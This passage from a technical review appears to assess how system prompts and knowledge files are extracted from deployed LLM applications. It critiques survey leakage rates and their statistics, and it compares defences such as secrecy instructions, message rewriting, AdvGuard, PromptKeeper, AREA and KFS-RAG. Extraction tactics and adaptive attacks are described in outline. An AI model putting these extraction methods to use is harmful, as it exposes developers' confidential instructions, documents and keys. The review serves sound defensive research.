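The paraphrases are a serious reason to doubt the claim of complete success. Developers train models to give a consistent account of who made them and what they refuse to do. A model that repeats this account in every conversation will get a high consistency score even if it isn't quoting a prompt.

A model may not have a prompt to quote. Zheng and colleagues reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, where the customer normally supplies the system prompt, as the Nevan researchers did. The company behind a model may or may not add hidden instructions of its own. In one reply, Claude Opus 4.5 described its identity and principles but denied having a verbatim document. That reply could have been a disguised refusal or a correct answer, and the consistency score cannot distinguish the two.

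Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer at least once. Companies are unlikely to write a rival's name into their own system prompts, so the wrong names probably came from training. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that contained other models' output. Six of the 11 never named the right developer. Three gave the right name when the researchers told them which service they were running on, which suggests that some replies depended on the question.

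The consistency score did not reliably separate these models from the others.

| Model | Same tactic | Different tactics | Average | What the replies contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.869 | 0.950 | 0.909 | Text resembling the published prompt |
| Mistral Large | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.859 | A claim that Anthropic had developed it |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.846 | 0.809 | 0.828 | A template presented as fictional |
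| Step3 | 0.851 | 0.689 | 0.770 | Three different developers, depending on the tactic |

Mistral Large scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex despite naming the wrong company. The GPT-5.2-Codex result is also doubtful. After 11 messages, the model produced a template for an imaginary assistant. Zheng and colleagues write that this template mirrors the structure of the actual prompt, but they had no copy of that prompt to compare it with.

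The wrong names do not prove that everything else in those replies was invented, since a model could misstate its developer and still paraphrase real instructions. The right name also does not show that the other 30 models were reading a prompt, because they could have learned it in training.

Zheng and colleagues anticipate the objection that JustAsk's extracted prompts are invented, and they offer three kinds of evidence against it. The text JustAsk extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI has published, and it included the markup and details of a subscription. For a sub-agent of Claude Code, the similarity to the prompt in the software package was 0.94. The third kind of evidence is JustAsk's results on two coding tools with public source code. These are good reasons to believe that JustAsk can recover real prompts. But only Grok, of the 41 models, gave a verbatim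 extraction, and Claude Code is an application that certainly has a system prompt. Neither result is much evidence about the 28 models that gave only general principles.

The third kind of evidence is that the extracted texts have the expected structure, with 91% explicitly stating which instructions take priority. But a model that has learned how system prompts usually look could reproduce that structure in an invented one. The 91% figure is also hard to reconcile with the full results, which mark an order of priority for only 12 of the 41 models. Even if all five of Claude Code's prompts had one, the total would be 17 of 46, or 37%.

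The researchers conclude from this evidence that their method captures genuine prompts, not fabrications. They are more cautious in their limitations, where they acknowledge that most of the recovered prompts are descriptions and that, without a public original, the score "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy". They also note that they reached the models through OpenRouter and that companies may have changed their prompts since January 2026.

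A control experiment could answer much of the objection. Zheng and colleagues classify 23 of the 41 models as open-weight, so a tester could run those on her own computers with an empty system prompt and send them the same requests. Any text that matched the original extraction would be the model's description of itself. She could then add a prompt with arbitrary details and see whether they appeared in the replies. For closed models, she could not be sure the prompt was empty, but she could still supply her own prompt and check whether the supposed extraction changed.

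## Comparing leakage rates across applications and platforms

In five surveys of deployed applications, researchers obtained system prompts from between 80% and 97% of the applications. Rates for knowledge files range from 41% to 100%. These figures should not be used to rank platforms, because the researchers chose their applications differently, made different numbers of attempts and counted different things as leaks.

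### Five surveys

Four of the surveys cover only OpenAI's GPTs. Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tested 16 GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 from an online catalogue, within weeks of the launch of GPTs. In 2024 Su and colleagues chose 1,000 GPTs, favouring those that could analyse data, run code or handle files. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, started from a random sample of a large catalogue of the GPT store. Wu and colleagues tested only the top-ranked GPTs in each category. Only Yang and colleagues compared several platforms.

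| Survey | Sample | Component | Tries | What counted as a leak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 216 GPTs | System prompt | Up to 3 | The wanted text in any try | 210 (97.2%) |
| Yu and colleagues | The 24 GPTs with files | Knowledge files | Up to 3 | The wanted text or file in any try | 24 (100%) |
| Su and colleagues | 1,000 GPTs | System prompt | Not stated | The researchers' reading of the reply | 920 (92.0%) |
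| Su and colleagues | The same 1,000 GPTs | Knowledge files | Not stated | The researchers' reading of the reply | 412 (41.2%) |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 4,648 GPTs | System prompt | One fixed query | Yes or no | 4,318 (92.9%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 96 top-ranked GPTs | System prompt | One basic query, several runs | The prompt in the reply, consistently across runs | 77 (80.2%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 24 files in five GPTs | Details of knowledge files | One basic query, several runs | The requested details in the reply | 24 (100%) |
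| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 applications on six platforms | System prompt | Each query 10 times, number of queries not stated | The developer's confirmation, or 7 of 10 replies and two reviewers | 1,064 (88.7%) |

For Ogundoyin and colleagues, the table uses a sample of 4,648 GPTs rather than the 14,904 in their abstract. The abstract reports that 92.20% of the 14,904 leaked their prompts, while the body of the paper gives 92.90%. The paper's figures for the store's nine categories add up to 4,318 leaks among 4,648 GPTs, which is also 92.90%. The researchers tested only 200 GPTs in each of the two categories for GPTs without a specific subject, although these categories contained about 10,700 of the 14,904.

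The mistake hardly affects the rate. In those two categories, 92.75% of the tested GPTs leaked, compared with 92.91% in the other seven, so weighting each category properly would still produce about 93%. But the mistake makes the survey seem to offer more evidence than it does, and pooling the five surveys by sample size would give this one more than three times the weight it should have. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* repeats the figures 14,904 and 92.2%, and other papers may copy them from there.

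### Six platforms under one procedure

Yang and colleagues' survey provides the best evidence on differences between platforms because it used the same procedure on all six: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. They selected 200 applications from each platform, balancing the sample by popularity, function and category, and took their attack queries from public collections. The published results label the platforms A to F without identifying them.

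| Platform | Leaking applications out of 200 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% | 84.7% to 93.3% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% | 86.4% to 94.6% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% | 89.5% to 96.5% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% | 75.6% to 86.4% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% | 80.1% to 89.9% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% | 90.1% to 96.9% |

The paper doesn't report the intervals in the last column, but they follow from the counts. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, if researchers drew many samples in the same way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ applications, it is approximately

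$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The margin of error for platform D is $1.96\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.19 / 200}$, or 5.4 percentage points. Platform D's interval ends at 86.4% and platform F's starts at 90.1%, so sampling chance probably doesn't explain the gap between them. The intervals for A and B overlap almost completely. A researcher would have to test about 3,100 applications on each platform before a gap as small as the one between A and B exceeded the margin of error.

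Overlap is only a rough guide. The intervals for A and D overlap slightly, but the better test looks at the difference itself, whose margin combines the uncertainty of both rates:

$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

The difference between platforms A and D is 8.0 points, plus or minus 7.0, which excludes zero. But six platforms make 15 pairs, and with that many comparisons a few differences will look real by chance. Under a stricter threshold that accounts for all 15, only D's differences from C and F remain significant.

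The intervals also cover only sampling error. They assume random sampling, whereas Yang and colleagues selected applications to be representative, and they do not include mistakes in deciding what was a leak. They also do not explain why leakage rates differ between platforms. Platform D may run a more resistant model or filter replies, or its developers may write different kinds of application. The GPT Store and Poe mainly host simple assistants built around a prompt, while the other four platforms support tools and multi-step workflows. The shop's owner would need to put the same assistant on each platform to find out whether the platform itself affects the leakage rate.

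### What the leaked prompts contained

All the leaked prompts in Yang and colleagues' survey contained the application's main tasks and rules, enough for a rival to copy how it worked. Far fewer contained anything more sensitive.

| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and workflow details | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
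| The developer's personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as keys and private service addresses | 1.6% | 17 |
| The platform's internal safety rules | 0.8% | 9 |

The 4.7% is the share of prompts that contained knowledge-document material. The researchers did not try to extract documents separately, so it is not a leakage rate for documents and can't be compared with the 41.2% or 100% that other surveys report for files.

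Roughly 553 of the leaking applications (52%) had instructions against disclosure. Nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that kept their prompts also had such instructions. The leakage rate among applications with these instructions in this survey was therefore between 80% (553 of 689), if all 136 had them, and 100%, if none did.

All six operators acknowledged the researchers' reports, but when the paper was published, Yang and colleagues were still waiting to hear what the operators would do about the problem. The paper does not name the platform behind each leakage rate, so readers cannot tell whether Alibaba and Baidu, the two operators that rated the leaks as medium severity, had higher rates than the others.

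### How the number of tries changes a rate

If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

Agarwal and colleagues reported an average success rate of 17.7% for a single message. Ten independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once in $1 - 0.823^{10}$, or about 86%, of cases. They happened to report the same rate after a second message that rebuked the model. Two studies could therefore both report 86%, one by following up with a rebuke and the other by trying a single message ten times.

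Researchers also combine the results of repeated attempts in different ways. The next table shows how often an application would count as leaking under four rules, given its chance of leaking on each attempt.

| Chance per try | One try | Any of 3 | Any of 10 | At least 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.7% | 17.7% | 44.3% | 85.7% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% | 17.2% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.2% | Over 99.9% | 87.9% |

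Yu and colleagues used the "any of 3" rule, while Yang and colleagues used "at least 7 of 10" where a developer did not confirm the leak. Yang and colleagues made more attempts with each query but set a much harder test, which suits their aim of excluding invented prompts. Their 88.7% rate may understate what an attacker could obtain, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. But they counted an application as leaking if it failed the test on just one query, which raised the rate. Without the number of different queries, another team can't work out by how much or reproduce the procedure.

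The formula assumes that every application is equally likely to leak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters in a study of jailbreaking. The study put 100 forbidden requests to Llama 2, a 2023 model, under 49 settings for how the model picks its words. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time on average at all but the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness. More random settings made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and 49 tries were enough to turn a small chance into a likely success.

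The same applies to prompt leakage. Let $p_i$ be application $i$'s chance of leaking per try. The expected share of $n$ applications that leak at least once is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^K.$$

A researcher cannot convert an average single-try leakage rate into a ten-try rate without results for each application. An average of 17.7% per try gives a ten-try rate of 86% only if all applications have the same chance of leaking. If half of them leak 35.4% of the time and the other half never do, the ten-try rate is 49%. If 17.7% of them always leak and the rest never do, it is still 17.7%.

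A low limit on attempts can also make a target look safe. In a test by Yu and colleagues, four of the researchers, all experienced attackers, tried to extract the prompt of a defended GPT with the code tool enabled. All four succeeded within ten attempts, needing seven, two, five and nine, but only one would have succeeded with a limit of three.

Changing the attack can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues' basic query failed on 19 of the 96 top-ranked GPTs, so they tried 12 other methods on those 19. The best of these, which fills the conversation with many examples of compliance, succeeded on 16, or 84.2%. This rate is not directly comparable with the basic query's 80.2%, because it covers only GPTs on which the basic query had failed. Together the two methods extracted the prompts of 93 of the 96 GPTs, or 96.9%, nearly the same as Yu and colleagues' rate from 2023.

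Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreaks with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first counted as successful if any of 392 replies complied, while the second had only one reply. An attack with just a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. In their own test, they repeated plain requests 50 times and succeeded on 83% of them, not far below the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 specialised attacks. These two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different judges. Still, anyone who claims that a new extraction attack works better should first show that it beats repeating a simple one.

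### All applications, or only those with files

Yu and colleagues reported a file leakage rate of 100%, which they calculated from only the 24 GPTs that had knowledge files because an application without files cannot leak any. If they had divided the same 24 leaks by all 216 GPTs, the rate would have been 11.1%.

Su and colleagues calculated their 41.2% rate by dividing by their whole sample of 1,000 GPTs. They attribute the failures to a setting that prevented users from running code, but they don't report how many of the GPTs had files. The rate among GPTs with files would be 41.2% if all 1,000 had them, and 100% if only the 412 that appeared to leak did. The true rate is probably between the two, but some of the 412 may be false alarms, because the researchers had no ground truth to check them against.

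A developer who is about to upload a file needs the leakage rate among applications with files. A platform operator estimating how many applications need attention can use the share of all applications that leaked files. Researchers can serve both by reporting three counts: applications tested, applications with files, and applications that leaked files.

The uncertainty in a leakage rate also depends on whether a study counts GPTs or files. Yu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both report success in all 24 cases, but Yu and colleagues counted GPTs, while Wu and colleagues counted files, 17 of them in a single GPT. Files in one GPT share a system prompt and a model, so they are likely to leak or stay hidden together. The interval formula above gives a margin of zero for a perfect score, which is wrong. An exact calculation puts the lower end of the 95% interval at $0.025^{1/n}$, which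 is 86% for 24 independent GPTs but only 48% for the five in Wu and colleagues' sample. Their result is therefore compatible with a true rate of about one GPT in two.

### Popular applications and typical ones

A survey of top-ranked applications covers the ones people see first, but most applications in a store have few users. Ogundoyin and colleagues ranked GPTs in each category by a combination of conversations, ratings and reviews, and compared the top 35%, middle 30% and bottom 35%. Less popular GPTs were generally more vulnerable to the seven attacks they tested, and in some categories 95% to 100% of the least popular GPTs leaked their system prompts. The top group was also highly vulnerable.

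This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues' basic query succeeded less often than the similar one that Ogundoyin and colleagues used. Its success rate was 80.2% (95% interval 72% to 88%), and the larger survey's interval was 92.2% to 93.6%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Popularity is only one possible explanation, because OpenAI had also introduced newer models by then, and Wu and colleagues required consistent results over several runs.

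A rate calculated per application gives an assistant with ten users the same weight as one with a million. In Ogundoyin and colleagues' sample, a single GPT accounted for 2 million of about 18 million conversations, or 11%. The share of conversations that take place with a leaky GPT could therefore change by 11 percentage points depending on that one result. For a store with several groups of applications, the overall rate is

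$$p = \sum_h w_h\,p_h,$$

where $p_h$ is the leakage rate in group $h$ and $w_h$ is that group's share of the total. With shares of applications as weights, $p$ describes the store's catalogue. With shares of conversations, it describes what users encounter. Yang and colleagues' 88.7% does neither, because it gives all six platforms equal weight whatever their size.

### Surveys from different years

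Surveys of GPTs found system prompt leakage rates of 97.2% in 2023, 92.0% in 2024, and 92.9% and 80.2% in 2025. These rates are weak evidence of improvement because no two surveys used the same sample and rules, and Wu and colleagues' second attack removes most of the apparent decline. The first three rates are also out of date because they describe older models.

An application's leakage rate can change even if its developer does nothing, because the platform may replace the model. Ogundoyin and colleagues asked some of the GPTs they tested which model they used, and those that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. This is weak evidence, since models often misreport their identity. The rate can also change when developers rewrite their prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a large study of system prompts, uses a company's dated release notes to measure how the company's prompts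 grow and how much their text changes between versions. A survey should therefore report the dates of its tests as well as its publication date, and name the model if the operator will confirm it.

Cumulative counts can make leakage rates appear to change when they haven't. Ogundoyin and colleagues plotted the cumulative number of vulnerable GPTs by creation date. The curve rose steeply in late 2023 and flattened in January 2024, and they suggest that security updates may have contributed to the flattening. Developers were also creating far fewer GPTs by then, so the curve would have flattened even if every new GPT had been vulnerable. Dividing the number of vulnerable GPTs created each month by all the GPTs created that month would show whether the rate fell too.

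The most direct way to measure change is to test the same applications again with the same queries, but some will no longer be available. Ogundoyin and colleagues drew 16,717 GPTs from a March 2024 catalogue and could no longer find 1,813 (11%) of them when they updated the data in early 2025. If developers tend to remove neglected, leaky applications, the overall leakage rate will fall even if none of the remaining applications has improved. A second survey should therefore compare only the applications present both times and report the missing ones separately.

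### What one yes or no leaves out

Suppose a researcher tests 200 applications on each of two invented platforms.

| Platform | Full disclosure | Partial disclosure | No disclosure | Yes-or-no leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 150 | 30 | 20 | 90% |
| South | 20 | 160 | 20 | 90% |

A yes-or-no score rates platforms North and South equally, though a rival could copy the system prompts of 75% of the assistants on North word for word and only 10% of those on South. Counting only full disclosure would give rates of 75% and 10% for the same replies. None of the five surveys reports full and partial disclosure of system prompts separately, so readers cannot tell which platform in Yang and colleagues' survey resembles North and which resembles South.

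Leaks from GPTs are also harder to score because OpenAI places its own standard text around the developer's instructions. Yu and colleagues print a reply that recites OpenAI's introduction and stops where the developer's instructions should begin. They treated such replies as incomplete and tried again. Su and colleagues' printed example of a prompt leak contains only OpenAI's description of ChatGPT and its rules for making images. A survey that counts such replies as leaks will overstate how many developers' prompts leaked. To avoid this, researchers can remove the platform's standard text before scoring or score it separately.

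Even with the same definition of a leak, a judge can make different mistakes on different platforms. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. It tends to miss successes on one system and raise false alarms on the other, so it reports rates of 46% and 60%. The judge's errors alone produce this 14-point gap, which is larger than the 12.5-point gap between the highest and lowest platform leakage rates in Yang and colleagues' study. Yang and colleagues had two people check each suspected leak that a developer had not confirmed, which should reduce errors, but they don't report an error rate for each platform.

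### The minimum a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, compare the same quantities, check that each test case fits the definition, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack. For leakage from applications, this means giving the details below for each component. The example is an invented survey of shop assistants on one platform.

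| What to state | System prompt | Knowledge documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 200 assistants drawn at random from 5,000, of which 12 were unavailable | The same |
| Denominator | The 188 assistants tested | The 60 that had documents |
| Hidden text | The developer's instructions, without the platform's standard text | The chunks fetched for each query, with confidential ones marked |
| Source of the true text | The developers | The operator's retrieval records |
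| System tested | Dates, model version, and tools switched on | The same, plus the number of chunks fetched per query |
| Attempts | Five queries, ten times each, in a new conversation every time | The same |
| Combining attempts | Best reply out of 50, with the average for a single try also given | The same |
| Scoring | The measure, and the cut-offs for partial and full disclosure | The same, plus the score after ordinary questions |
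| Scoring errors | Missed leaks and false alarms in a hand-checked sample | The same, checked separately |
| Result | 94 full, 47 partial, 47 none | 12 full, 18 partial, 30 none |
| Full disclosure, with 95% interval | 50% (43% to 57%) | 20% (10% to 30%) |

Researchers should also keep the result of every attempt and share these results without exposing the developers' text. Another team could then recalculate the rates for three attempts instead of 50, or for a different cut-off. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their comparison because the records from earlier studies were not detailed enough.

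## How defences change the measured leakage

The bicycle shop can try to protect its hidden text by telling the assistant to keep it private, rewriting or blocking suspicious messages, checking each reply before the customer sees it, or replacing the readable system prompt with vectors that nobody can recite. It can also keep the access key out of the model's input. A test of any of these defences has to measure the quality of ordinary answers as well as leakage, because an assistant that refuses every message leaks almost nothing.

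### Instructions in the prompt

Developers can add a sentence or two instructing the model to keep the hidden text private. Agarwal and colleagues added about 43 tokens telling their models to treat the prompt's contents as sensitive. With this instruction, GPT-4's leakage rate after the second message of their attack fell from 99.9% to 3.5%. Gemini's fell only from 43.2% to 41.0%, and the rate for Mixtral, an open model, rose from 89.2% to 95.4%.

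Those 2024 results are dated, but a plain instruction also did little when Zheng and colleagues tested four models from late 2025. It cut the average similarity of the extracted text to the true prompt by only 6.0%. A list of attack types, with signs for recognising each and directions for responding, cut the similarity by 18.4%, from 0.719 to 0.587. The reduction ranged from 15.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 21.8% on GPT-5.2.

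The catalogue seems to describe the same tactics that the attacker used, so it might be less effective against new ones. It also adds to the hidden text, and if an application leaked it, attackers would learn what the model had been told to look for. The test measured only similarity, not whether the longer prompt made ordinary answers worse.

Shen and colleagues tested whether instructions could protect knowledge files. They took three defensive texts from GPTs that had refused to release their files, and used each text alone and with each of three ordinary system prompts. They then tried to download four test files from each resulting GPT.

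| System prompt | Files released with defence 1 | With defence 2 | With defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Prompt 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Defence 1 worked only on its own, and defence 2 worked only with one of the system prompts. Defence 3, which explicitly forbade downloading and copying, worked best. There was only one GPT for each combination, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Still, a developer can't assume that an instruction that worked in someone else's application will work in her own.

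### Rewriting and blocking messages

Agarwal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite each user message as a question about the application's subject. The first message of their attack contained a genuine question, so the rewriter usually kept the question and dropped the request for hidden text, and leakage fell almost to zero. The second message contained only the rebuke and the request, and the rewriter often preserved their meaning. Rewriting added 58 tokens per query and a second model call, which delays the reply.

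The table shows leakage after the second message. The five prompt changes were worked examples, the secrecy instruction, a separate turn for the user's message, instructions before and after that message, and tags around each part of the input. Together they added 383 tokens. The seventh defence required replies in a fixed data format.

| Defence | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 92.7% |
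| Five prompt changes together | 30.2% | 93.7% |
| Fixed reply format | 67.8% | 64.5% |
| Rewriting | 49.8% | 84.8% |
| All seven | 5.3% | 59.8% |

These averages match the results for individual models only if Claude 1.3 and Mistral 7B are left out. With both models included, all seven defences cut leakage from 84.7% to 4.6% on closed models and from 94.3% to 56.0% on open ones. The paper does not break down the defended results by its four labels, so we cannot tell from them whether the defences protected the system prompt or the documents more.

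Some defences increased the measured leakage. The worked examples raised Llama 2's first-message rate by 36.4 percentage points, at least partly because the examples were themselves hidden text and the researchers counted their disclosure as a document leak. Fine-tuning a small model, Phi-3-mini, on more than 1,300 extraction attempts did not help. Without other defences, its second-message rate was 95.5% before the training and 97.2% after.

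AdvGuard, a defence that Nayan and colleagues built, blocks messages instead of rewriting them. A small classifier first estimates the risk of each message by itself. The software then links the message to the most similar earlier one in the session, provided the similarity $w$ exceeds a threshold. A group $C$ of linked messages has the score

$$s_C = \sum_{(i,j) \in C} w_{ij}.$$

An attacker who keeps rephrasing one request builds up a high score. Once a group has at least 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high. If it is, a neural network classifies the pattern of links as resembling either extraction or a customer revising a letter. If the network detects extraction, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

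Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on attacks mixed with ordinary single questions. It detected between 91.1% and 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. When the ordinary traffic was real multi-turn conversations, it detected every attack message and wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of the ordinary messages. AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

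Only the first classifier checks short attacks. On its own, it detected 69% of attack messages in the conversation tests and at least 95% in a separate test with other attack collections. AdvGuard also cannot connect messages sent from different accounts. It was designed and tested for system prompts, so its results don't show whether it would stop a crawler that collects documents through ordinary questions.

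### Checking the reply

The simplest output check searches for copied text, which a translation or paraphrase can evade. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, test instead whether a reply depends statistically on the system prompt. For a reply $r$ of $n$ tokens to a query $q$ under system prompt $p$, they calculate the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$M(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(r_t \mid p, q, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1}).$$

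Before deployment, they collect two sets of replies to ordinary questions, one generated with the system prompt and one without it, and estimate how $M$ is distributed in each. For a new reply, they calculate

$$\Lambda(r) = \frac{g_{\text{with}}(M(r))}{g_{\text{without}}(M(r))},$$

where each $g$ is the estimated density of that value in one set. A high ratio means that the reply resembles those generated with the prompt, so PromptKeeper flags it. The developer chooses a tolerance $\alpha$, the share of prompt-dependent replies that the test may pass as safe. Jiang and colleagues normally set it at 5%. They call such a missed leak a "false positive", whereas most studies of leakage use that term for a false alarm.

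When PromptKeeper flags a reply, it generates a new one using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions. It does not refuse, because a refusal can also leak information. If the shop's software refused whenever a reply revealed the prompt, a rival could make the assistant repeat a series of guesses at the voucher limit and learn the right one from the refusal. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack with a hidden word limit.

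The researchers tested PromptKeeper with 79 system prompts from real GPTs. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the average similarity between attack replies and the true prompt from 91.0 to 73.1 (maximum 100). Replies generated with no system prompt scored 73.2, so PromptKeeper removed nearly all the leakage this measure could detect.

Yang and colleagues found that PromptKeeper had much greater drawbacks on their benchmark, LeakBench. The benchmark contains 50 system prompts, 200 attacks for each of three small models, and about 5,000 ordinary questions. They explain that PromptKeeper works best when harmless replies have similar values of $M$. LeakBench's ordinary questions are open-ended, so the values vary more and more harmless replies look like leaks.

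Suppose harmless replies have an average $M$ of −1.0 and the software flags anything above −0.8. If the values follow a normal distribution, it flags about 2% of harmless replies when the standard deviation is 0.1 and about 25% when it is 0.3. With each false alarm, the software replaces an answer that followed the shop's instructions with one that did not.

The definition of leakage may add to the problem. Developers write system prompts to influence answers, so a good answer usually depends on the prompt. A test for any such dependence will tend to flag good answers along with leaks.

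PromptKeeper also requires token probabilities that many commercial services do not provide. In a RAG application, the input changes with every question, so PromptKeeper would have to estimate the two distributions again each time. It is therefore mainly a defence for fixed system prompts.

### Learned vectors in place of text

A model converts each token into a vector. A developer with access to the model can also supply vectors that don't correspond to any words, and adjust them until the model behaves as desired. PromptObfuscation replaces the whole system prompt with such vectors, while SysVec inserts them into the model's middle layers. Both methods remove the readable prompt from the input, so the model can't copy it. However, the developer fits the vectors to the prompt's effects on a limited set of examples, so they may lose any rule that the examples don't cover.

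Yang and colleagues' own defence, AREA, keeps the readable system prompt. It adds a defensive instruction followed by eight trained vectors, which are meant to counter attention drift, the tendency of attention to favour the attacker's query over the defence. Training minimises

$$\lambda_t L_t + \lambda_b L_b + \lambda_u L_u.$$

The first term rewards attention to the defensive instruction, the second rewards a fixed refusal when the model is attacked, and the third keeps ordinary answers close to those of the undefended model. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between secrecy and usefulness. Without the third term, the model produced incoherent text.

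Each cell of the next table gives two LeakBench ratings from GPT-4.1, both on a scale from 1 to 10. The first measures how much of the system prompt leaked under attack, and the second measures the quality of ordinary answers. A good defence has a low first rating and a high second one.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive instruction | 4.73 / 7.29 | 6.14 / 7.64 | 5.76 / 6.64 |
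| Random tokens around the prompt | 5.37 / 7.24 | 6.02 / 7.13 | 5.40 / 6.00 |
| Repetitive text before the prompt | 5.66 / 7.40 | 5.63 / 7.42 | 5.67 / 6.26 |
| Decoy prompt | 5.51 / 7.11 | 6.20 / 7.21 | 5.25 / 6.30 |
| Limit on the length of quotations | 6.08 / 7.63 | 7.09 / 7.59 | 6.39 / 7.09 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 3.99 | 5.85 / 5.57 | 2.53 / 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 / 4.34 | 1.12 / 5.34 | Not applicable |
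| SysVec | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.95 / 4.13 |
| AREA | 1.57 / 6.53 | 1.40 / 7.13 | 2.06 / 6.27 |

The five defences that add text to the prompt kept answers useful but allowed heavy leakage. PromptKeeper allowed less leakage on two models, but on Llama 3.1 it allowed about as much as those five defences and gave worse answers. PromptObfuscation and SysVec nearly stopped the leakage but also made answers much worse.

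AREA leaked slightly more than either of the other two defences on every model where they could be compared, but its average usefulness score, which combines answer quality and consistency with the undefended model, was 33% to 45% higher. Training took about nine minutes per system prompt, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for the other two. Whether AREA's balance is better depends on the application. Most shops would not accept worse answers for a slightly lower risk of leakage, but a developer guarding a credential might.

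The researchers also built three working assistants on a newer model, Qwen3-30B. PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of the assistant with a simple persona, but not of the one with many rules or the one that retrieved documents. AREA preserved the behaviour of all three. The shop could use any of these vector defences only if it ran the model itself or its platform offered them, because an ordinary customer of a commercial model can send only text.

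### Less copying, much the same meaning

*KFS-RAG* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) protects documents by rewriting the retrieved chunks before they reach the main model. A small model drafts an answer and shortlists the three words or phrases in the chunks that receive the most attention. It removes each in turn and keeps the one whose removal most changes the probability of the draft. A larger model then writes a few facts about that keyword, and the main model receives only those facts.

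In a test with general-knowledge questions and attacks aimed at particular content, the defence reduced the average Rouge-L score of the leaked text by about three-quarters, from 0.913 to 0.238. Similarity in meaning fell less, from 0.916 to 0.714. Some of the remaining similarity may come from the shared subject, but similarity was only 0.499 when the researchers gave the main model just the keyword. The facts therefore seem to have disclosed a good deal that the keyword did not.

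Rewriting can still protect details that a question does not require, such as a phone number elsewhere in the same chunk, but it can't hide a fact that the answer needs. For example, if a customer asks whether a cracked shell means that a helmet has been in an accident, and the shop's staff note contains the answer, the rewritten note has to keep it.

The defence barely changed the quality of answers to the general-knowledge questions, but on questions that required several documents, the Rouge-L score against the reference answers fell from 0.593 to 0.474. The extra model calls also add time and expense.

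Filters for system prompts can create the same false impression. Nayan and colleagues tested PLeak, the attack that optimises its queries on a substitute model, against Qwen 2.5. Removing copied prompt text from replies cut the rate of exact recovery from 95% to 11%, but similarity in meaning to the original prompt fell only from 0.99 to 0.61. A rival may need only an accurate paraphrase to copy the shop's assistant.

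### Attackers who adapt and customers who do not attack

A defence tested only against a fixed list of attacks may fail when attackers change their messages. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote new attacks aimed at AREA's weaknesses. With AREA, the leakage ratings stayed between 1.00 and 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence.

The researchers then used a language model to revise its attacks over many rounds. When its only feedback was the replies, leakage rose slightly. When they used the true prompt to select its best attempts, the similarity between the leaked text and the prompt reached about 0.67 after 90 rounds, about the same as in the main test with a plain defensive instruction. The replies mostly paraphrased the prompt, so a test for verbatim text would have missed much of the leakage.

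Real attackers don't have the true prompt to guide them, so this estimate is deliberately pessimistic. Giving less weight to ordinary answers in training restored some of AREA's protection.

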